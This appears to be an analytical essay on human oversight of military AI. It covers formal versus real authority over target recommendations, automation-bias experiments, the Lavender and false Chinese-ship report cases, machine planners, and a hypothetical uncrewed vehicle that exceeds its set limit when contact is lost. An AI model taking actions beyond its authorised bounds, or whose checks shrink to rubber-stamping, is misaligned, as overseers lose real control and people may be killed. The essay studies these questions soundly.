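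| Many AI safety researchers fear that AI will decide who lives and who dies | Function |
| US policy and law require human responsibility for any use of force | None of the three dimensions |

Horowitz objects to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because "nobody knows what they mean". It might cover defensive guns such as Phalanx or a missile that homes in on a radar and can't be recalled, or it might cover only weapons that search for their own targets when no one can stop them. He says about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s, and these are often automated systems like Phalanx.

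A profile removes much of this confusion. For target selection, Phalanx has a human on the loop, and the pilot chooses the radar before firing the homing missile. Only the searching weapon selects targets with the human out of the loop. Anthropic could refuse to supply models for the searching weapon without condemning the other two. The Pentagon could defend those two without asking for a language model in any of the three weapons.

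The sorting also clarifies the objection to language models. Phalanx runs on fixed rules, and the tank-hunting munition Horowitz describes uses a classifier trained for one narrow task. Someone can accept both and still think a general-purpose language model is too unreliable to select targets. Horowitz thinks Anthropic is probably right about this, and that the Pentagon held back for the same reason. If so, the two sides agreed about the technology at the time, and he has some reason to call the quarrel "needless".

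They may still disagree about the future. An objection to unreliable models lapses once the models become reliable enough. Horowitz would consider a weapon ready when it is at least as good as existing ones. Better performance would not satisfy someone who thinks that no machine should choose whom to kill. Sorting the claims separates the objection to the tool from the objection to the function, but it can't show which one is right.

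A profile also cannot settle who should judge whether a model is ready, because a supplier and the military could agree on every entry and still disagree about that. Horowitz relies on the Pentagon to follow its own rules and the law. He adds that commanders have strong reasons to avoid unreliable weapons, because their own lives depend on them. That incentive is strongest for failures that endanger the troops using the weapon, and weaker for a weapon that protects them well but sometimes mistakes civilians for soldiers. A supplier that doubts the military's judgement may want a limit in its contract, while the military may not want a company to decide which lawful weapons it can use.

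An assurance that "a human is responsible" identifies who must answer for an attack but doesn't establish the command relationship between the human and the weapon. Horowitz points out that the legal requirement for human responsibility is the same for a bow and arrow, a guided missile and an autonomous weapon, so a commander can be responsible for launching a weapon that nobody can stop. He also explains that the Pentagon's directive governs how the military develops and fields autonomous weapons, while separate policies on the use of force govern human involvement in particular decisions.

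The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" also excludes the target-recommendation program, because an officer approves each target. A company could therefore refuse to power fully autonomous weapons and still supply the model that writes the list of targets. Schneider introduces the interview by saying that the real risks come less from killer drones than from generals who trust their dashboards too much.

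## When human approval leaves the decision with the machine

The target-recommendation program's profile lists a human in the loop for target selection, regardless of how officers approve its targets. One officer might compare each recommendation with recent photographs and reject the doubtful ones, while another might have 40 recommendations to clear in an hour and see only a name, an address and a score for each.

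Both officers have formal authority, but the second may have little real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) applies this distinction to organisations such as companies, where top executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose. The executives could refuse, but they rarely know enough to pick something better.

### A model of who decides

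In the model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several possible projects is worth carrying out. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, independently of each other. There are three possible results:

- If the superior is informed, she carries out the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends.
- If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends the project he prefers and she approves it.
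- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The subordinate has real authority in the second case. The probability of this case is (1 − E)e, the chance that the superior is uninformed multiplied by the chance that the subordinate is informed. The table applies this formula to an officer and a program that is informed in 90 per cent of cases (e = 0.9).

| Who is informed | What happens | Probability | Well-informed officer (E = 0.8) | Poorly informed officer (E = 0.1) |
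|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | The officer's choice prevails | E | 80% | 10% |
| Only the program | The program's choice prevails | (1 − E)e | 18% | 81% |
| Neither | No attack | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 2% | 9% |

Both columns have the same program, and the officer has the same formal authority in each. The program's real authority rises from 18 to 81 per cent only because the officer knows less.

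This result depends mainly on the assumption that an uninformed superior would rather accept the advice than do nothing. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that the superior's formal authority becomes useless only because of this assumption. It is reasonable when a missile is about to hit a ship, because doing nothing may be fatal, but much less reasonable for a planned strike on a house, which can usually wait.

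Suppose nine out of ten recommendations are right, and a right attack has a benefit of 1. If a wrong attack does harm of 5, approving a recommendation without checking it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, so the officer should approve it. If the harm is 20, the average is −1.1, and the officer should refuse any recommendation they cannot check. In that case the program has no real authority, even if the officer knows very little.

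An officer can also refuse to approve until the program supplies evidence. This works if the evidence is what Aghion and Tirole call "hard" information, which the other party can verify immediately and without effort. A dated photograph of a rocket launcher comes fairly close to this. A confidence score is "soft" information because the officer can't verify it and can only choose whether to believe it.

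The subordinate in the model may prefer a project because it helps his career. A program may also select for something other than what the officer wants. For example, if developers train it to imitate past approvals, it may recommend the kinds of target that officers used to accept, even after the commander's priorities have changed.

The adviser's aims affect both how good the unchecked choices are and how much checking is worthwhile, although the formula (1 − E)e doesn't include them. In the model, the marginal benefit of checking is proportional to 1 − αe, where α measures how well the subordinate's preferred project serves the superior. With e = 0.9, this is 0.19 if α is 0.9 and 0.55 if α is 0.5, so checking is nearly three times as valuable with the less trustworthy adviser. A superior who knows the adviser is less trustworthy will investigate more, but an officer who wrongly believes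 that the program shares their aims will not.

In the model, an uninformed subordinate admits it and recommends doing nothing. If a program always makes a recommendation, with or without good grounds, its recommendation prevails whenever the officer is uninformed, so its share is 1 − E, or 20 and 90 per cent in the two columns. The model also leaves out mistaken confidence, because each party either learns the truth or learns nothing.

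Aghion and Tirole find that a superior can benefit from taking on too much work, because she then interferes less and her subordinates try harder when she is less likely to overrule them. Software doesn't try harder when it is supervised less, so this argument doesn't justify keeping an army's officers too busy to check it.

### How people respond to advice

Superiors in the model know how far to trust their subordinates, but real people can misjudge this. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its quality justifies, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject it when it deserves trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

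Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they called it thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

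Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them trust the system more than they should.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a May 2025 repeat of the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

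Those figures are low partly because the advice was right in about half of the rounds. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched their answers in 8.3 per cent of rounds and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also used advice sensibly, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while hardly distinguishing between human and AI advisers.

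The paper suggests that military education helped, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 per cent, which is little better than chance. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but this may not capture everything that made the cadets better.

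One other finding needs caution. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the same rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than over-reliance. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so this would mean that people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

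People deferred much more in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

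| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, and they never learned whether it was right. Its friendly human shape made little difference. In the second experiment, people deferred to the humanoid robot in 67.9 per cent of disagreements, and in 65.1 per cent when the machine only showed its answer in a text box.

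Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military procedure, and their participants were not soldiers. Still, compared with West Point, having a way to check seems to matter a great deal. Participants there could check the aircraft against a guide, while the people facing the robot had only their memory of something they had seen for less than a second.

The percentages are not directly comparable, though. The West Point figures include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and matched the bad advice, so the participant could not switch to it. The figures would be higher if they counted only rounds in which the first answer differed from the advice.

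Human advisers can also influence decisions in this way. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a hypothetical war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Of the cadets with a robot adviser, 48.8 per cent changed their answer, compared with 47.6 per cent of those with a human one.

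When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had already changed their answers changed them again. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again.

None of these experiments tested serving officers, and the researchers controlled the advice in all of them, so they provide little evidence of how often a current AI system would mislead a trained targeting team. They do show that a person with the final say may often defer to a bad adviser, and that this tendency varies widely with the task and the person.

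### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that, early in the war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the claim and adds that personnel did this despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. In some early accounts, the people approving strikes had only seconds to decide on each one.

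The Israeli military denied this in April 2024. It told *The Guardian* that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reporting. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they write that the claim about seconds was "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted. They do not dispute that Israel used the system to generate targeting recommendations.

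Both sides therefore accept that Israel had software that sorted information about suspected militants. They disagree about whether it identified targets and how carefully people checked the results. The public evidence on those points is mostly anonymous testimony and official statements.

If the 10 per cent figure is right, the amount of checking would make a large difference. Of 1,000 recommendations, 100 would be wrong. Officers who investigated 80 per cent of the recommendations and recognised every mistake among those would approve 20 wrong targets, while officers who investigated only 10 per cent would approve 90.

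The explanation about confidence levels changes who is responsible, but it doesn't show that officers controlled each decision. If commanders order their staff to approve every recommendation above a certain score, the commanders decide how many mistakes to tolerate, but which people die because of those mistakes still depends on the software. The officer who approves each name may control neither. This need not involve automation bias, since the officer is following an order.

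### The false report about a Chinese ship

The second case involves intelligence rather than a list of targets. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story of 18 September, describes a report that circulated in the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

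Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises how CNN's sources explained the mistake. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

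The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that the analyst had used AI to produce it, and found the mistake. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

All of this comes from unnamed sources. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters in Hawaii did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites two sources for the claim that armed personnel were preparing to board, with aircraft already in the air, while Ynetnews cites four.

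Keating calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's conclusion without checking it properly, but not of the officials who read the report, because they did not know at first that AI had helped produce it. They trusted a familiar format and, presumably, the analyst behind it. A former Air Force intelligence officer told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

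Having several people who could stop the operation gave less protection than it might seem. If three people each have an even chance of noticing a mistake, and each has separate information, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If the second and third only read what the first has written, that chance may remain close to 50 per cent. The probability E in the model concerns only the officer's own information, so a second look at the machine's conclusion doesn't count.

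The chatbot strongly influenced the military's plans, but it did not have real authority over the final decision. The officials investigated before they acted, and called off the operation. This agrees with another result in the model, that superiors investigate more when they have more at stake. They are more likely to investigate when the target is a ship belonging to a nuclear power than when it is an ordinary one.

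### Whether speed shows rubber-stamping

The war with Iran also raised the question of speed. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command system that ran Anthropic's Claude, helped the United States generate and prioritise targets.

Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that the United States struck 1,000 targets on the first day, or about one every 86 seconds. This pace doesn't rule out proper review, because people can review different targets at the same time and spend longer than 86 seconds on each. With 50 reviewers on duty around the clock, each target could have had 72 minutes of one person's attention. If three people had to examine every target separately, each could have spent 24 minutes on it.

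Reviewers may also have examined many of the targets before the war began. But a single commander who had to approve all 1,000 during the day would have had at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. The pace of the strikes is therefore consistent with careful review or with almost none, depending on how many people reviewed the targets and when.

Staffing may be the better reason to worry. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven before 2026 to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If 1,000 targets arrive in a day, 2,000 people working around the clock could spend a combined 48 hours on each, but 20 people could spend only 29 minutes. Most of the 2,000 would not have been checking targets, and there is no evidence that 20 people did all the work in Iran. Still, an army that uses software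 to reduce staff may remove people who would have noticed mistakes.

Aghion and Tirole give two reasons why a busy or hurried superior loses control. She has to divide her attention among all her subordinates, so each additional one makes it harder to learn about any of them. When a decision is urgent, she gains less by waiting to investigate, so she is more likely to approve the proposal after a cursory look, or without looking at all if she trusts the subordinate enough.

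Summers goes further, arguing that AI now "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it. Like Heyns in his point about nanoseconds, Summers overlooks the time an officer has when the attack can wait. He is more persuasive when he argues that armies built their oversight for decisions that people reached at human speed, and should redesign it now rather than abandon it.

More time doesn't always help. On the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause and that Maven's role is still in question. An officer with 72 minutes and the same outdated database would probably have approved the strike, while one with two minutes and a recent photograph might have stopped it. Palantir has since changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before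 recommending a target. This may improve the recommendations, but it doesn't give the officer a separate way to check them.

### The case for accepting advice

Leaving real authority with a machine is sometimes justified. Under the model's assumptions, the superior would do worse on her own, so she approves proposals she can't judge. If a program identifies 90 per cent of vehicles correctly and an officer 70 per cent, an officer who always follows her own judgement will make three times as many mistakes as one who always accepts the program's.

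In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 made the opposite mistake by accepting a wrong classification. Telling officers to be more sceptical of these systems would help to prevent accidents like the Patriot shootdown but could cause more like that of Flight 655.

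Officers need a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and some advice includes information that helps them do so. In one version of the model, the subordinate can give the superior information that makes investigating easier, and she then investigates more. A program could similarly show the officer the original images, their dates and any evidence against its conclusion. The officer would be better informed and might agree with the program more often while leaving less of the decision to it.

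Research on interfaces offers some support for this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the best designs encourage people to think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the advice, or showing it only when they ask. Such delays reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but they still need testing on more serious decisions.

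Schneider drew the warning about generals and their dashboards from the interview with Horowitz, who also helped to write the West Point study, which is fairly optimistic about future officers. The warning and the study are compatible because a cadet in the experiment could see the aircraft, whereas a general sees a display that combines the work of many people and programs and may hide how uncertain that work is. Heyns had raised the same problem of access to information for people supervising weapons.

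The West Point study also warns that an army could write procedures that instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Training individual officers to resist automation bias would do little to correct such procedures.

### Records that would show who decided

The rate at which officers approve the program's recommendations is a poor measure of how often the program's choice prevails. If officer and program select the same target nine times out of ten when both are informed, the well-informed officer (E = 0.8) approves 92 per cent of recommendations and the poorly informed one (E = 0.1) approves 99 per cent. The approval rates differ by only seven percentage points, but the program's choice prevails in 18 per cent of cases with the first officer and 81 per cent with the second.

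Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but point out that subordinates stop proposing projects they expect their superiors to reject. Similarly, if developers retrain a program on officers' past decisions, it will make fewer recommendations that the officers would reject, so they will overrule it less often even if they are as careful as before.

Better evidence would come from records of how officers reached each decision:

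- **The officer's first judgement.** Officers could record their own view before they see the recommendation, as participants did in the experiments. This would show how often they disagreed with the program and who gave way.
- **What the officer saw.** The record should include the images and sources on the screen, their dates, and anything the officer consulted that the program had not used.
- **Time and workload.** Logs should show how long each officer spent on a target, how many others were waiting, and how many people were on duty. These figures would settle the question about the strikes on Iran far better than the total for the day.
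- **The instructions.** If officers had orders to approve everything above a certain score, investigators need to know who set the score and what error rate they expected.
- **The results.** Later investigations should record which approved targets were mistakes, and whether evidence of the mistake was available at the time. A sample of rejected and discarded targets would reveal mistakes in the other direction.

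An army could also measure how well officers check the program's output by planting errors in an exercise. If officers reject 16 of 20 planted errors, they catch about 80 per cent of errors of that kind. If they reject only two, they catch about 10 per cent. The planted errors would have to resemble those the program makes, and the workload would have to match that of a real operation, because officers who know they are in a quiet exercise may check more carefully than they would in a war.

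## Functions above the single weapon: planning, priorities and orders

An officer can check every target on a list carefully and still have no say in what the list contains, or why the army wants to attack those targets this week. Somebody, or some program, has already set the priorities. Military staffs make many decisions of this kind, and software could take over at least five of them:

| Function | What a machine might determine | Effect of a mistake |
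|---|---|---|
| Ranking targets across a campaign | Whether to attack bridges before fuel depots | Hundreds of attacks do little good or come in the wrong order |
| Allocating forces | Which brigade gets the only drone squadron | Another brigade has no cover when it needs it |
| Drafting plans | Which three options a general sees | The general never hears of the best option |
| Issuing orders | When a convoy leaves, and by which road | People drive into danger |
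| Changing the rules of other systems | How an object must fly before a missile defence treats it as a threat | Every battery that uses the rule makes the same mistake |

The last function may have the widest effects. People set the criteria that led Patriot to misclassify a Tornado jet as a missile. A program that could rewrite such criteria for every battery at once would affect whether each aircraft in the area was fired on, even though the program itself selected no targets.

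The CNAS framework can cover all five functions, since a profile only needs another row for each. But Scharre and Horowitz applied it to the tasks in a single attack, especially target selection. Under their definitions, a planning program does not make a weapon system autonomous as long as a person decides to attack each specific target, however much the program influences the campaign.

### A drone and a planner

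One hypothetical system is a drone that searches 4 square kilometres for ten minutes, looking for one type of rocket launcher. It has one warhead, and nobody can recall it. A second hypothetical system, the planner, is a program that ranks every target in a campaign for a month. Each morning it proposes 100 attacks and assigns them to aircrews and drones, and an officer must approve the plan before anyone acts on it.

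| | Drone | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Command relationship | Out of the loop for target selection | In the loop: an officer approves each plan |
| Scope | One attack on one type of vehicle in a small area | Up to 3,000 attacks on any type of target |
| Duration | Ten minutes | 30 days |
| Reversibility | Nobody can stop the attack | The officer can withdraw a plan before the attacks begin |
| Power to set tasks for others | None | Assigns work to crews and to other drones |

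The drone is more autonomous if we judge only by the command relationship, but the planner has far more influence if we judge by scope, duration or the power to set tasks. Scharre's bounds on a weapon's autonomy cover scope and duration but not reversibility or the power to set tasks. The power to set tasks matters little for a single weapon because it rarely gives orders to anyone.

The table makes reversibility look easier to judge than it is. If the officer notices on the tenth morning that the planner has given bridges too high a priority, she can correct that day's plan. But the army may already have carried out 900 attacks and destroyed bridges it needed to cross.

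The comparison also depends on whether we count the share of attacks that are wrong or the total number. Suppose the drone attacks something on every flight and is wrong one time in ten. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the planner's targets are wrong and the officer catches four-fifths of those mistakes. About 1 per cent of the planner's approved attacks are then wrong, compared with 10 per cent of the drone's. Over the month, though, the planner causes 30 wrong attacks, while one flight of the drone causes 0.1 on average, so the army would have to launch 300 of the drones to cause as many.

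We can't rank the planner above the drone without further argument, because it is less powerful in at least one respect: an officer approves its plans and can withdraw them. Ranking the two systems requires weighing those safeguards against 3,000 attacks, and the three dimensions don't provide a way to do that. The safeguards may also be weaker than they look. If the officer spends two hours on each plan, she has 72 seconds per target, and the planner may have most of the real authority even though she holds the formal authority.

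### When the machine directs people

The planner gives tasks to people as well as to drones. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect such arrangements to become common, with software choosing the targets and setting the goals while people do the physical work. They compare these teams to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body. By contrast, Scharre had promoted "centaur warfighting", in which humans lead teams of machines. A centaur has a man's upper body on a horse.

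Computers can combine data from drones, satellites and intercepted signals faster than people can, but robots struggle with mud, snow and loose objects. The officer who chooses an artillery target is therefore easier to replace than the crew who tow and load the gun. Amazon's warehouses already work in a similar way. Software decides where to store each product to save time, and workers could not find the goods without its instructions.

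A soldier's headset might mark someone as a threat, using data from sensors the soldier can't see. If the software is usually right, a soldier who ignores its advice puts the rest of the squad at risk. Sparrow and Henschke expect this advice to acquire the "force of orders", and they think armies that accept this will defeat armies that don't.

This step is weaker than the first. Warehouse workers follow the software because their employer requires it, but a soldier who ignores a headset disobeys nobody unless a commander has told the squad to follow it. People may come to defer out of habit, as many did to the robot adviser in Holbrook's experiments, but a duty to obey has to be imposed by a human, who can decline to do so. Sparrow and Henschke also suspect that Phalanx and C-RAM are already minotaurs, since operators are unlikely to contradict them. However, they give no figures for how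 often operators contradict the systems, and C-RAM's operators check the target with their own eyes.

Their most extreme case is an AI general, which they called "not yet feasible" in 2023. An AI can master a wargame by playing it repeatedly, but they thought simulations did not represent real terrain, weapons and populations accurately enough for the results to carry over to war.

Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that whether a team is a minotaur can depend on where one draws its boundary. For example, a squad may take orders from software that is itself under an officer's command. The CNAS command relationship covers only the officer's command of the software, because its three categories (in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop) describe what a human can do about a machine's actions and assume that the human is in command.

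If the planner directs a truck crew to deliver shells by the river road and an officer can cancel the order, the profile would list a human on the loop. This describes the officer's role correctly but leaves out the crew's. An added entry should record whom the machine directs, whether they may refuse, and to whom they can appeal. Two planners under the same officer could differ greatly here if only one planner's crew may turn back when the road looks dangerous.

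Sparrow and Henschke are uneasy about letting machines give people orders. One objection, based on Kant, is that people should never be treated merely as tools, and a machine cannot show the respect this requires. But they admit that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes, that soldiers consent to this when they enlist, and that machine command might prevent friendly fire and save soldiers' lives. They also point out that someone who thinks machines must not give people orders can hardly accept machines that kill people, so the objection would apply to armed drones as well as planning systems.

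### Reasons to doubt that armies will adopt it

In the US Army War College podcast *AI* (2023), Scharre replied to Sparrow that militaries had been slow to adopt AI. A former defence secretary had called it his first priority, yet AI received only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Professional identity can also slow change. Naval crews resisted steam because they thought a sailor's work was to climb masts and handle rigging, not to tend engines. Navies eventually adopted steam, however, so this is a reason to expect militaries to delay adopting AI rather than refuse it.

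Scharre's point about understanding is stronger. He thought militaries would welcome a machine that was faster or more precise, but would hesitate over one that did something "spooky and weird" for reasons nobody could follow. Programs that play chess and Go have made moves whose value people recognised only much later in the game, but a general can't wait until halfway through a war to learn whether a strange plan was sound.

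Sparrow himself added that few people may want to join an army that treats them as "fodder for the machines", and that human generals may lose their skills if machines make the decisions. He had also asked people who said AI would outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, and few said they would.

An army may also lose the trust of civilians. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a later episode from the US Army War College, Sparrow imagined asking a soldier at a checkpoint why he was there and being told that a computer had sent him. Henschke expected civilians to distrust an invading force that let AI make its strategic decisions, even if the force obeyed the laws of war.

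*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US cadets were more willing to deploy in human-directed teams. But Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the War College, said in the podcast that training could lead cadets to trust and support minotaur warfare. He added that senior officers already support AI systems they don't trust, because they believe the technology will keep them ahead of an adversary.

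Most of these doubts apply more to an AI acting as a general than to software that ranks targets or assigns routes. Speed is a large part of such software's appeal, and an officer can see roughly what it is doing.

The clearest reports of wartime use also concern ranking. Maven was reportedly used in the war with Iran, but that doesn't show that it ran the campaign, since officers may have changed its ranking or rejected much of it. The West Point experiment of May 2025 tested advice about single aircraft, not plans.

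Other examples are proposals or stated interests rather than working systems. In a 2022 request for information, the US Army listed "machine assisted mission planning" among its interests. In *Autonomy and the Future Force* (2016), Andrew Massie, a Royal Air Force pilot, gave a digital planner as an example of what machines might do. It would monitor every air mission and suggest options for the next day's operations.

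A machine can also affect plans without being given a planning function, as the chatbot did when it misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. Sparrow had warned in 2023 that AI would spread through staff who used it for routine correspondence, even if the bureaucracy banned it. A profile that lists only officially assigned functions would miss such uses.

### What a superior keeps when delegating

An officer who delegates decisions to a machine planner can treat it like a human subordinate, setting bounds and expecting a report when it comes close to one. Massie thinks the bounds should be tighter for less predictable tasks. A flying instructor gives a novice direct commands and relaxes control as the student improves. Fuel balancing on an aircraft needs little supervision, while a task against a thinking enemy needs much more. By this reasoning, a campaign planner needs close supervision even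 though it works far from the front, because the enemy will react to its plans.

Hepworth and colleagues develop a similar idea, which they call "meaningful human command". They contrast it with meaningful human control, by which they mean that a human oversees a system directly and can intervene. Their alternative follows mission command, NATO's philosophy of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. The machine acts by itself within the commander's intent.

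They illustrate this with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and must send a recommendation if changing route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle visible, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time, and informs the commander.

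Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent to the journey, or about four minutes in an hour instead of the permitted three. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the detour partway through.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well. It probably is when the obstacle is a fallen tree, because the soldier might have died during a delay. But the commander could not have refused the detour while the link was down, and approving it later did not give her control over the decision. The same behaviour would be alarming in a drone that left its permitted area because its commander's intent was to destroy rocket launchers. Commanders therefore need to specify which limits a machine may exceed when it loses contact and which it must never exceed.

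*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) earlier proposed putting such permissions in writing, in an "advance control directive" modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would work with the system in simulations, slowing down fast decisions and speeding up slow ones, and then authorise particular actions for later. This would give them time to think about attacks too fast for anyone to follow, or patrols too long and dull for anyone to keep watching. Unlike a patient's directive, which concerns the patient's own body, a commander's concerns other people and has to hold up against an enemy who is trying to create a situation it doesn't cover.

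Intent, limits and reports are of little use if the superior can't take the authority back. Revoking it requires a working link and someone else who can do the job. Massie cites an old irony of automation, that a person who must step in for a machine needs all the skill and awareness required to do the task without it. If the army has dismissed its human planners, the officer can still switch off the machine planner, but she will have no plan the next morning, so she can hardly use that power.

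Revocation is even harder when a machine can assign tasks to other machines. Hepworth and colleagues would allow a machine to divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. If the planner has launched 40 drones that nobody can recall, shutting it down stops the next plan but not the drones. The officer could require separate approval before the planner uses any weapon that she can't recall.

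### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Governments can also declare that people must keep a particular function. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point.

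The statement covers a command function, the decision to use a type of weapon at all, whereas most definitions of autonomous weapons concern the choice of a particular target. It sets no threshold of sophistication, so a simple timer that launched missiles would violate it as clearly as an advanced AI would.

It is less clear about the command relationship. Suppose a system would launch unless the president cancelled within five minutes. A government might call this human control, because a person could stop the launch. A rule requiring a person's order for every launch would exclude such a system.

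The statement also does not mention the functions that precede the decision, such as detecting missiles, judging whether an attack is real and ranking possible responses. A president with a few minutes to act might know only what a warning program had reported and see only the options that software had ranked highest. The president would still make the decision that the statement protects, but software would have heavily influenced it.

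Sparrow would draw the line more widely. He said in the 2023 podcast that nobody should start a war because a machine chose to, which would also cover non-nuclear wars. This rule is harder to apply because a conventional war can grow out of many smaller decisions about where to send ships, when to raise the alert level and which aircraft to treat as hostile.
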